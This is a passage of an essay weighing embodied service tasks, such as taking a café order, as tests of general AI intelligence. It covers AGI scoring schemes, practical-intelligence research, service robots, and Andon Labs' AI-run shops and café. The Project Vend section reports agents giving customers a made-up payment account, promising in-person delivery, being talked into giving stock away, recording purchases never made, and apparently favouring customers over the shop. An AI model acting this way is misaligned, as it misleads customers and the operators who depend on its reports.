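Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from this model and give each one ten points, which they divide among narrower tasks. Under visual processing, for instance, perception is worth four points, making images and videos three, visual reasoning two and scanning a scene one. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. The points add up to an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI.

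| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Probabilities with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Which side the refrigerator is on when you face the kitchen window | 2 | 4 |
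| Long-term memory storage | The name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Drawing circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The test covers much more than text. Auditory processing includes four points for recognising speech and three for a voice that sounds natural and keeps a conversation going without long delays. The speed items include reaction times. In one visual item, called "embodied reasoning", the machine has to choose the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, without moving the zip itself. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want the score to reflect the mind itself, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

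They also have a reason to distrust whole jobs as tests. On a broad task, a machine can use a strength to cover for a weakness, which they call a "capability contortion". Their main example is a model that cannot store lasting memories and instead keeps everything that has happened in its context window, the text it can consult at one time. This may work for an afternoon but fails when the job takes weeks. A café robot could deliver every order in a short trial by using the same workaround, and only a separate memory test would expose the gap.

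A total can hide a gap too. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the sum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the arithmetic instead, using the generalised mean:

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is the score on one ability as a fraction of its ten points. When p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. Lower values of p give weak abilities more influence. At p = ½, the same ten scores come to about 49%, and as p approaches zero, a single score of zero brings the result down to zero. The paper combines the results over a range of p and puts GPT-5 at 24%.

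This gives some support to the case for embodied tasks. A whole job already works like one of the stricter averages, because a waiter who forgets who ordered the juice fails no matter how good he is at arithmetic.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026. Co-author Adam Khoja forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast.

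### Why stop at the body?

The strongest objection to leaving the body out is Tan and Jaiswal's reply that the same reasoning would also exclude vision and language. A very well-educated woman who has been blind from birth cannot recognise a face in a photograph or follow a maze on a screen, so she loses many of the points for visual processing and falls short of the 100% that counts as general intelligence. But eyes are sensors, and if the aim is to measure the mind and not its sensors, her blindness should not lower her score.

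Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they count abilities that well-educated adults frequently have, and most such adults can see. But most of them can also carry a full cup across a room, so a test based on typical human ability would include physical skills as well as vision. A test of purely mental ability would exclude both. Including vision but not physical skills therefore requires some further reason.

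The CHC model might supply a reason to leave out the body but keep vision, since it includes visual processing based on how people's test scores vary together. But factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests sample, and the tests behind the model were all cognitive. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces the preference for such tests through the history of schooling. An 1854 report that led to Britain's written civil service exams aimed at "establishing a proper distinction between mechanical and intellectual labour". Pothos and Widdows remark that under such a system, the person who can describe a broken boiler in writing and order the parts seems more intelligent than the person who mends it. Turing's sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities follows the same distinction. This history shows that convention had a large part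 in drawing the line, though not that the line is in the wrong place.

The argument for leaving out vision also applies to language. Pothos and Widdows cite recent brain imaging studies which found that abstract reasoning can occur without language, contrary to what philosophers and scientists had claimed for centuries. If a test is meant to measure reasoning, it could in principle leave out words too. ARC-AGI-3 already comes close, since it gives no written instructions.

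We can accept all this and still hold that a test needs some channel for giving the machine information and some channel for getting its answers, but that no particular channel is essential. In Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) come close to this position. They write that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each additional one probably helps. On this view, neither the blind woman nor a machine without hands loses anything that matters. The stripping argument therefore undermines the boundary that Hendrycks and colleagues drew much more than it undermines the claim that a mind can do without a body.

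Burnell and colleagues nevertheless include motor control among the abilities that they say a generally intelligent system should be expected to exhibit. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the others together. Motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators", is listed under generation, alongside producing text and speech. Morris and two of her 2023 co-authors, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also co-wrote this paper, and its inclusion of motor control fits awkwardly with their earlier principle.

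How much motor control matters would depend on the scoring, which has not been settled. The plan is to give a system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same varied set of unpublished tasks for each faculty, and to report the percentage of people the system beats. The three profiles in the paper are all of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build new ones. The café order depends heavily on metacognition, attention and social cognition, since the robot has to know when to ask, notice that the customer has gone and guess what she still wants.

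### Skill that practice can buy

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to a different feature of service tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Designers can achieve almost any level of skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it a great deal of practice. Chollet therefore wanted a measure that rises with the difficulty of the new tasks a system masters and falls with the amount of built-in knowledge and experience it needed.

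Two robots might each deliver nine café orders out of ten. One trained on recordings of 10,000 café shifts, and its programmers added a rule for customers who change seats. The other had never seen a café before it spent one morning following a waiter. An examiner who counts only deliveries would give them the same mark, although the second has shown far more intelligence in Chollet's sense. A benchmark that met Rohrer's "task focus" criterion would make the same mistake, because the criterion ignores how a system acquired its ability.

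The objection that a robot may succeed through prior practice is a good one, but it applies to the scoring and gives no reason to leave out the body. An examiner could teach two robots a procedure new to both, such as collecting glasses by colour, and count the demonstrations each one needed. Hall's coffee test already includes something similar in the week of instruction he would allow a ten-year-old. Exams taken on a screen face the same objection, because a language model that passes a law exam has read more law than any student. In practice, prior training is hard to measure, because a company may not know, or may not reveal, how much relevant practice its robot has had.

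Pothos and Widdows reject efficiency as a criterion. In their view, it doesn't matter whether an intelligent act came from built-in structure or from learning, or how efficiently the agent produced it. People also depend heavily on built-in structure, since visual perception evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years. They think people hesitate to call the chess computer Deep Blue intelligent because it could do only one thing, not because it used brute force. That criticism would apply equally to a robot that could only wait on tables.

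The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and the test needs no robot. For a while it separated people from machines sharply. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra then did far better, though its score depended heavily on which of two setups it used. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model was the same both times. The difference was the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

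This makes it harder to measure a mind apart from its equipment, since a harness is equipment and here it made a difference of 37 points. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this is like concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator. But if the software around a model can count as part of the system, it is harder to justify excluding wheels and a gripper.

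### People who cannot move or speak

Chen and colleagues' point about Stephen Hawking applies more generally. Some people who cannot move or speak because of injury or disease are as intelligent as anyone else. They could not fetch a bottle of juice and hand it to a customer, so they would fail the café task despite having general intelligence. There is no obvious reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. Some of these people have never been able to move, so the argument does not depend on people who once could.

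What this refutes depends on what the test's supporters claim for it:

- **Passing is necessary** if everything with general intelligence would pass. One intelligent person who cannot pass is enough to refute this, so the argument succeeds.
- **Passing is sufficient** if everything that passes has general intelligence. Refuting this would take a machine that passes without being generally intelligent, and a paralysed person is not an example of one.
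- **Passing is good evidence** if systems with general intelligence pass much more often than systems without it. The argument doesn't refute this either, though it does affect what a failure means.

To illustrate the last case with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of generally intelligent systems would pass the café task, since many of them have no suitable body, and that only 2% of other systems would. An observer who starts out undecided, at 50%, should become about 95% confident that a machine is generally intelligent if it passes. If it fails, the observer's confidence should drop only to about 38%. Passing can therefore be strong evidence of general intelligence even when failing is rather weak evidence against it. Tan and Jaiswal's claim about what would convince people requires only that passing be strong evidence, but anyone who treats a robot's failure in a kitchen as proof that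 AGI has not arrived also needs failing to be strong evidence.

Supporters of embodied tests can also question whether the paralysed person would fail. At DAWN, a café in Tokyo, people with severe disabilities wait on customers by steering robots from home. Given the right controls, a person who cannot lift a cup may do the whole job, including noticing that a customer has moved. If every candidate, human or machine, used the same robot, the test would exclude far fewer intelligent people. It would still exclude some, such as a person who can communicate only by blinking and could not respond quickly enough in a busy room.

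The argument from disability also applies to typed tests. Some patients are conscious but cannot communicate at all, and they would fail every test that anyone has proposed. We credit them with intelligence because of what we know about their lives and about human brains. We would need some other evidence of intelligence for a machine that fails in the café, and the argument from disability allows for such evidence but doesn't supply any.

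### One kind of body

A café is built for human bodies. The counter is at waist height, the doors have handles, and customers expect a waiter to stand in front of them and talk. An intelligent machine whose body was forty cameras and a ventilation system would do badly there. Pothos and Widdows argue that human intelligence is impossible to understand without the human body, but that our notion of intelligence in general "should not be tied to a particular embodiment". They want that notion to cover agents with quite different bodies, or with none.

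A few pages later, though, they make embodiment one of four elements of intelligence, along with invention, inference and self-awareness. They reason that a body creates needs, that needs drive behaviour, and that contact with the world lets an agent check its beliefs. They suggest that chatbots lack curiosity because they have no needs. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea of an intelligence that has no body. The most charitable reading is that an intelligent agent needs some kind of body, in which case the paper only partly supports leaving the body out of the test.

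Even that requirement gives little reason to use a waiter's job as a test. If the body matters because it creates needs, a robot looking after its own battery would be as relevant as one carrying juice. But Pothos and Widdows also say that the complexity of a task makes behaviour intelligent, whether the task involves language, mathematics or manual labour. By that standard, a complicated service job is good evidence of intelligence.

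The bias towards human bodies comes partly from how examiners write the task. Peng and colleagues define a task by its starting and target situations, so a target such as "the bottle is in the customer's hand" does not require arms or legs, and a drone could pass. This keeps the scoring neutral between bodies, though some would still suit the room better than others.

### Ng's remote worker

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which can cover much of customer service work without a robot. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes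 if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng objected that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions, and that a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. The original Turing test lets the judge ask anything, but he objected that it rewards deception. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. Ng's version keeps the judge's freedom but has systems do work instead of deceiving the judge. He also hoped that a public competition would reduce the hype around AGI, and he would consider it a good result if every system failed.

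A telephone call can test much of what the café order tests. The operator has to understand a vague request, decide whether to ask a question, remember the caller and recover when the plan goes wrong. Instead of a customer who changes seats, there is a caller who gets cut off and rings back from another number. The call happens in real time, and the caller may be annoyed. The training takes place during the test, so the judge can see how quickly the candidate learns, which partly answers Chollet's objection. The machine doesn't need a face, because Ng's remote worker has no webcam.

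The test leaves out finding the customer, handling objects and handing over the bottle. Ng can defend this with his definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Like Morris and colleagues, he then excludes physical tasks, and supporters of embodied tests will ask him, too, why work at a screen should count as intellectual when work at a counter does not. Ng appeals to popular opinion, because he believes the public takes AGI to mean a computer that can do most or all knowledge work. A survey could check that, but popular usage would settle only what the word means.

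The test has a weakness as a measure of generality. A machine that passes as a call-centre operator has shown that it can learn one job, and the next judge may set a much harder or easier one. To support the claim that a machine can do any intellectual task, Ng would need many judges and many jobs, each lasting several days, with a skilled human doing the same work for comparison. The test would then lose much of its cost advantage over testing a robot in a café.

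Supporters of physical tests can also object that callers put most of what they want into words. The woman in the café went outside without saying anything, and the robot had to infer from her empty chair that she had left. A judge could recreate part of this by having a caller fall silent halfway through an order. The operator would then have to work out whether the caller has lost the connection, changed her mind or gone to look for her bank card.

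## The view that such tasks measure practical competence

Some researchers think embodied service tasks are useful as measures of fitness for a job. A café owner choosing between two robots, for example, needs to know which one will get the orders right, not whether either is generally intelligent, and she would learn more from a few weeks of real orders than from an exam. On their view, a machine could wait on tables well without general intelligence, and even brilliant reasoning wouldn't guarantee that it did the job well. Psychologists have debated a similar distinction in people since the 1980s.

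### Two kinds of intelligence, or one

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. People use analytical intelligence on exam problems, where somebody else has defined the question, supplied the information and decided on the right answer. They use practical intelligence to adapt to their everyday surroundings, to change them, or to leave for better ones. A practical problem usually has several acceptable solutions, and people must often notice the problem and find the relevant facts before trying to solve it.

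Sternberg thought that practical intelligence depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job without being taught. To measure it, he and Richard Wagner described situations at work and asked people to rate possible responses. A café manager, for example, might rate ways of dealing with a baker who has delivered late three times. People scored higher the closer their ratings were to those of successful people in the field. In their studies of managers and academic psychologists, the scores correlated with some measures of career success but only weakly with scores on conventional intelligence tests.

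Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents (language models that act through software tools) real businesses to run, applies the distinction to machines. Its researchers built *Butter-Bench* to test practical intelligence, arguing that language models already beat people on many analytical tests. They define practical intelligence as coping with the messiness of the physical world. Sternberg's definition is broader and would include dealing with a difficult supplier by email, which requires no body.

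Linda Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, argued that Sternberg had not shown practical intelligence to be separate from general mental ability. She thought his evidence came from too few studies, with small and unusual samples. Some of the early participants were Yale students, who mostly do well on intelligence tests, and a narrow range of scores makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the correlation in the whole population is r, and the people in the study vary only u times as much in their test scores, the study should find about

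r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, the correlation in the study would be 0.28, so two abilities that are fairly closely related in the population would look only weakly related.

Gottfredson also cited a large body of research in which general ability predicts performance in nearly every job, most strongly in complex ones. Tacit knowledge might then be what able people learn from experience. In the same year, Nathan Brody reanalysed data from Sternberg's own test and found that its three parts overlapped considerably with one another and with general ability. Sternberg defended his evidence in the same journal.

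The critics have the stronger argument on whether practical intelligence is separate from general ability, but general ability leaves much of job performance unexplained. A standard estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance, from 1998, was 0.51. Sackett and colleagues (2022) revised it to 0.31, which would account for only about a tenth of the variation between workers. Experience and conscientiousness may explain some of the rest, so the gap doesn't prove that a separate practical intelligence exists, though it does give employers a reason to try people out at the job itself.

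### If the critics are right, what follows for machines?

Supporters of embodied tests might welcome Gottfredson's argument. If practical skill is mostly general ability applied to everyday problems, a robot's work in a café is evidence about its general intelligence, and nobody can dismiss its failures as merely practical.

However, Gottfredson's evidence is about differences between people. People have similar brains and childhoods, and those who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, but has never had to do an everyday job such as opening a shop. Its analytical and practical abilities could therefore be at very different levels, even if the two are correlated in people.

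Some evidence suggests that abilities are correlated in machines too. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared several hundred language models and found that those that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. But these were all written tests, so the result doesn't show whether the models with the highest scores would also be the best at running a shop. Finding out would require many models to run similar businesses under similar conditions. If models with higher exam scores also tended to make more profit, the critics' point would extend to machines, and a model that excelled at exams but kept failing in the shop would give us a reason to doubt the exams. If profits and exam scores were unrelated, the practical view would have stronger support for machines than it has ever had for people.

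### Project Vend

A few models have already run real businesses. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging service. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge when Claudius emailed them for help. The customers were real, but the staff also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

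Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful items. But it traded badly, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An employee questioned its 25% staff discount, given that 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

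By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, using six models between them. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, it wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

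Andon Labs attributes the Cybertruck sale partly to a lack of "general reason and intuition". This explanation is odd from a company that separates practical from analytical intelligence, because analytical tests are supposed to measure general reasoning. Both companies also suspect that the agents try to please customers, even at the shop's expense, because developers train the models to be helpful. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often improved its decisions, so the agent already had at least some of the necessary ability. An employer loses the same money whether the agent fails to see that a deal is bad or sees it and agrees anyway, but the two cases are very different for a test of intelligence.

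The second phase changed many things at once. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and stock records showing each item's cost. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. A second agent designed and sold merchandise. A third acted as chief executive and was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

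The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius was still easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also lent the setup to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who talked the agent into giving away its inventory.

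These customers were not typical. Andon Labs reports that they tried to fool the agents several times a day at each site, and concedes that this made the test less realistic. A shop in an ordinary office would probably have lost less to trickery. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run a vending machine much better than the agents. Petersson promotes the idea of AI-run companies, but he also admitted that when about 25 journalists sent one agent dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it had never made. It had ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

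### A shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the name, goods, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna follows events through security cameras, email and a phone line, while the employees stock the shelves and greet visitors. Andon Labs is their legal employer, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone.

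Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It warned the worker and arranged extra training but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its records for the policy. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out in August. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

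By September the shop had about $60,000 left, and sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to the press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers. He had to order a can of Olipop, a soft drink, from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. One employee said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, lists orders and schedule changes that no human approved beforehand, but the reporter thought people still had to approve everything.

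Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with an agent called Mona as manager and human baristas making and serving the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with bakery wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Sales in the first two weeks came to 44,000 kronor, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

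Mona did worse at running the café day to day. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. When a reporter visited for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a screen on the wall showed that the starting stake of 300,000 kronor had shrunk to 18,486 in under three months. Some of that money had gone on one-off opening costs, but the café was still not making a profit in November. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the model alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

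### What the people take over

In all three businesses, people do the physical work. Anthropic describes Project Vend's contact with the real world as "mediated by human labor". The division differs from one business to the next:

| Part of the job | Office shop | San Francisco shop | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and ordering stock | AI | AI | AI |
| Choosing staff | Not needed | AI | AI |
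| Taking a customer's order | AI, by message | AI, by telephone | Barista |
| Fetching and carrying | Customers and Andon Labs staff | Customers and shop staff | Barista |
| Noticing that a customer has moved | Not needed | Shop staff | Barista |

The experiments therefore test a manager's job. They keep real customers, real money and months of continuous work, but remove navigation and motor skill, so a clumsy gripper cannot explain poor results. This makes them much like Ng's test of a remote worker, except that the job lasts for months and the customers are not judges. They also leave out most of the café order that a robot waiter would have to handle. If a customer in Stockholm takes her coffee outside, the barista finds her, and Mona may receive no information about the move.

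The people also contribute judgement. The shop worker in San Francisco sometimes ignores Luna's request to check the stockroom because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. If a trial recorded only sales, staff who quietly corrected bad instructions would make the AI manager look more competent than it is.

Profit is also a poor measure of the manager because it depends on a café's location, rent and competitors. Many human owners lose money in their first year. A visitor quoted by Business Today (2026) walked past the Stockholm café twice before finding it because the sign was so small. A good manager would have put up a bigger sign, but might still not have made a profit there. For a fair comparison, a person would have to run a similar café with the same budget, using only the messages, telephone and records that the AI had. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much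 of these businesses' losses is due to the AI.

### A hundred and twenty eggs

Individual mistakes can reveal more than the café's financial accounts. In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. Andon Labs reported the purchase itself. Willison (2026) quotes that report in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, but objects that the experiment wastes outsiders' time.

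Mona could have messaged a barista at any time to ask whether the café had a stove. It may have placed the order because nobody had given it a list of the kitchen equipment, in which case it could reasonably have assumed there was a stove. Or it may have lacked perception, since a human manager would have walked into the kitchen and looked. In either case, a barista could have told it what was there. Mona also sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen with its application for outdoor seating, when it could have asked a barista for a photograph. Knowing when to ask is part of metacognition, which Morris and colleagues count as cognitive, so on their view the failure to ask does bear on general intelligence.

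Mona's next actions are better evidence than the order itself. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. By then it knew the café had no stove, so a camera would not have helped. Mona also tried to stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches, a mistake that a cook would recognize without visiting the café.

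Other mistakes have different causes. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, because Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit. An engineer might call that a missing database, but Hendrycks and colleagues would count it as a missing ability, since long-term memory accounts for 20 of their 100 points. The Ukrainian restaurateur Artem Yatsenko, quoted in InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), thinks the problem is that nobody gave the AI proper limits, not that it is stupid. Claudius did have such a limit. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, gave the shop's storage capacity and told it not to order much more than that. In San Francisco the clearest fault is in perception. Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of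 the floor for a loose coaster and asks an employee to pick it up.

An experimenter could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If a list of equipment stopped the egg orders, the fault was missing information. If only a camera in the kitchen stopped them, the fault was in perception. If a different model with the same records and instructions stopped ordering eggs, the fault was in the old model's reasoning. Project Vend's second phase cannot separate the causes, because it introduced new models and tools together.

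Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 at its Stockholm café to see how differently it would manage the business. A barista told Nextgov/FCW that Mona, the café's AI manager, became much stricter about stock and checked quantities down to the box. Yet on the day of the visit most of the menu was unavailable because Mona had not ordered the food. It had also booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

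## Whether specialised machines can already serve the public

Andon Labs' AI managers rely on people to fetch and carry things. Other machines have worked among the public since the 1990s, and engineers built nearly all of them for one kind of job. If a specialised machine can pass an embodied service task, passing it is weak evidence of general intelligence.

A pass is weaker evidence of general intelligence when more narrow machines would also pass. In the invented café example, an undecided observer was about 95% confident after a pass that the system had general intelligence, because only 2% of systems without it would pass. If preparation raised that share to 30%, the observer would be only about 57% confident. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the history of service robots shows which parts of a job engineers can prepare for and which have repeatedly surprised them.

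### Museum guides

In May 1997 a robot called RHINO spent six days giving tours of the Deutsches Museum Bonn. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that it ran for 47 hours and guided more than 2,000 visitors in the building and about as many over the internet. It fulfilled all but six of 2,400 requests, and five of those failures came from scheduled battery changes. It also had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage.

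At times more than a hundred visitors surrounded RHINO. Some blocked its way for long periods, tried to drive it towards a staircase, or lined up so that its sensors would take them for a wall. None of this worked, because RHINO compared its sensor readings with a map and ignored those that would have made it less certain of its position. It still used readings that didn't fit the map to detect people, since an object missing from the map was probably a person. RHINO then slowed down, sounded a horn and looked for a way round. Many visitors liked the horn so much that they kept stepping in front of the robot to hear it.

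The engineers drew RHINO's starting map by hand, including the glass cases that its sensors could not detect. The robot had 13 exhibits to explain and carried buttons, a screen and a CD player. The full list of its software includes no module for recognising speech. RHINO therefore coped with very unpredictable people as obstacles, but never had to work out what any of them wanted beyond a choice of exhibit.

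Its successor, MINERVA, worked for two weeks in a Smithsonian museum in 1998. Thrun, Bennewitz and colleagues (1999) report in *MINERVA* that the robot travelled more than 44 km and interacted with more than 50,000 people. Even if it worked ten hours a day for 14 days, it would have averaged about one person every ten seconds. Most of them must have met it in a crowd or very briefly, so the number of people a robot meets is a poor guide to how much they demanded of it.

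### GRACE goes to a conference

The robot challenge at the 2002 conference of AAAI, the main American association for AI research, came much closer to an embodied service task, although the robot received the service instead of providing it. The robot had to enter a conference centre in Edmonton, Canada, take a lift down two floors, find the registration desk, join the queue, register, and then go to the exhibition hall and give a talk about itself. Of the three entrants, only GRACE, a joint effort by five institutions, tried to do the whole task autonomously.

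GRACE completed every stage, but with human help. CNN reported that it took just over an hour and wrongly said that its human team had not helped. An assistant wearing a microphone headset had to repeat and correct his statements several times before the robot could use them. The judges helped clear a path through the onlookers. Before the run, somebody had put a large pink poster at the registration desk and green tape on the glass barriers, which the robot's laser could not detect.

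GRACE also had problems that nobody had prepared for. It misjudged where the queue ended and bumped into one of the judges. At the desk it kept repeating the same question because the team had not loaded the registration vocabulary. It had mapped the exhibition hall in advance, but exhibitors had since moved things, and it drove into a booth and stayed lost until someone gave it spoken directions back to its route.

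GRACE's best moment, though easy to miss, came on the way to the lift. It mistook a patch of wall for the lift door, checked it for a door's features, found none and announced that it would look nearby. The judges gave it an award for recovering from errors like this one. It also put its talk together on the spot, using phrases from the slides to retrieve explanations from a store of knowledge, though the audience probably could not tell the talk from a recording.

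The organisers had announced the stages, so the team could divide them up. Carnegie Mellon University handled the lift, the queue and registration, Swarthmore College handled reading name tags, and Northwestern University handled the talk. Each group solved a smaller problem than the one the challenge posed. GRACE's completed run showed that five groups of researchers could break a conference visit into parts and put the parts together again. That was a considerable achievement, but most of the credit belongs to the researchers. Preparing GRACE for a different task, such as a visit to the dentist, would have taken much the same work again.

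### Fabio and the beer

Fabio, a mass-produced humanoid robot of the Pepper model, worked for a week in a Margiotta grocery in Edinburgh. A group at Heriot-Watt University programmed it for the BBC series *Six Robots & Us*, broadcast in 2018. The NZ Herald reports that Fabio had directions to hundreds of items. At first customers enjoyed its jokes, high fives and offers of hugs, but when asked where the beer was, it gave answers such as "it's in the alcohol section".

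That answer is true, so a scoring rule that checked only facts would accept it, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know where the alcohol section is. Van Looveren (2018), in *Scottish store "fires" Pepper robot*, adds that background noise often prevented the robot from hearing the question and that it had too little room to move around. The owners gave it simpler chores and then ended the experiment.

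The press reported that the shop had fired Fabio. Oliver Lemon, the professor in charge, disputed this in Axios' *What really happened to Fabio the robot* (2018) and said the programme-makers had found that angle funny. His group had just come third in Amazon's contest for programs that chat. So a capable team with a list of the goods still could not prepare a robot for a week of ordinary questions in a noisy shop. That counts in favour of such tests, though less than if Fabio had heard the questions properly. A current language model would also probably handle the beer question easily.

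### How RoboCup@Home resists preparation

RoboCup@Home has been trying the longest to stop teams from building a robot for one known test. Teams learn the layout of the arena, a furnished mock home, only when they arrive, and have had about a day and a half to set up. The contest has also sent robots into real shops and restaurants nearby.

Its test of open commands is called General Purpose Service Robot. The robot hears three spoken commands, which may involve fetching something, finding a person or answering a question. One team's notes on an earlier version of the rules, *General Purpose Service Robot*, list 400 points for carrying out each command and a bonus of 100 for understanding one from a non-expert. A team lost 50 points per command if it had its own speaker give the command or bypassed speech recognition, and up to 400 if the robot got a person to do part of the work.

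These penalties count human help against the robot's score, which the accounts of Fabio did not do. In a test of finding guests, the score sheets by RoboCup@Home (2024) gave a robot 100 points for reporting where each guest was. They deducted 75 if the guest had to wave to be found and 150 if the guest had to walk over and stand in front of the robot. Under similar scoring, a café robot would lose more points than it gained if a customer had to come and collect her own juice.

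The penalties can also discourage good behaviour. The RoboCup@Home (2026) score sheets give 80 points for understanding a command and deduct some each time the robot asks someone to rephrase it, even though a good waiter would ask again rather than bring the wrong drink.

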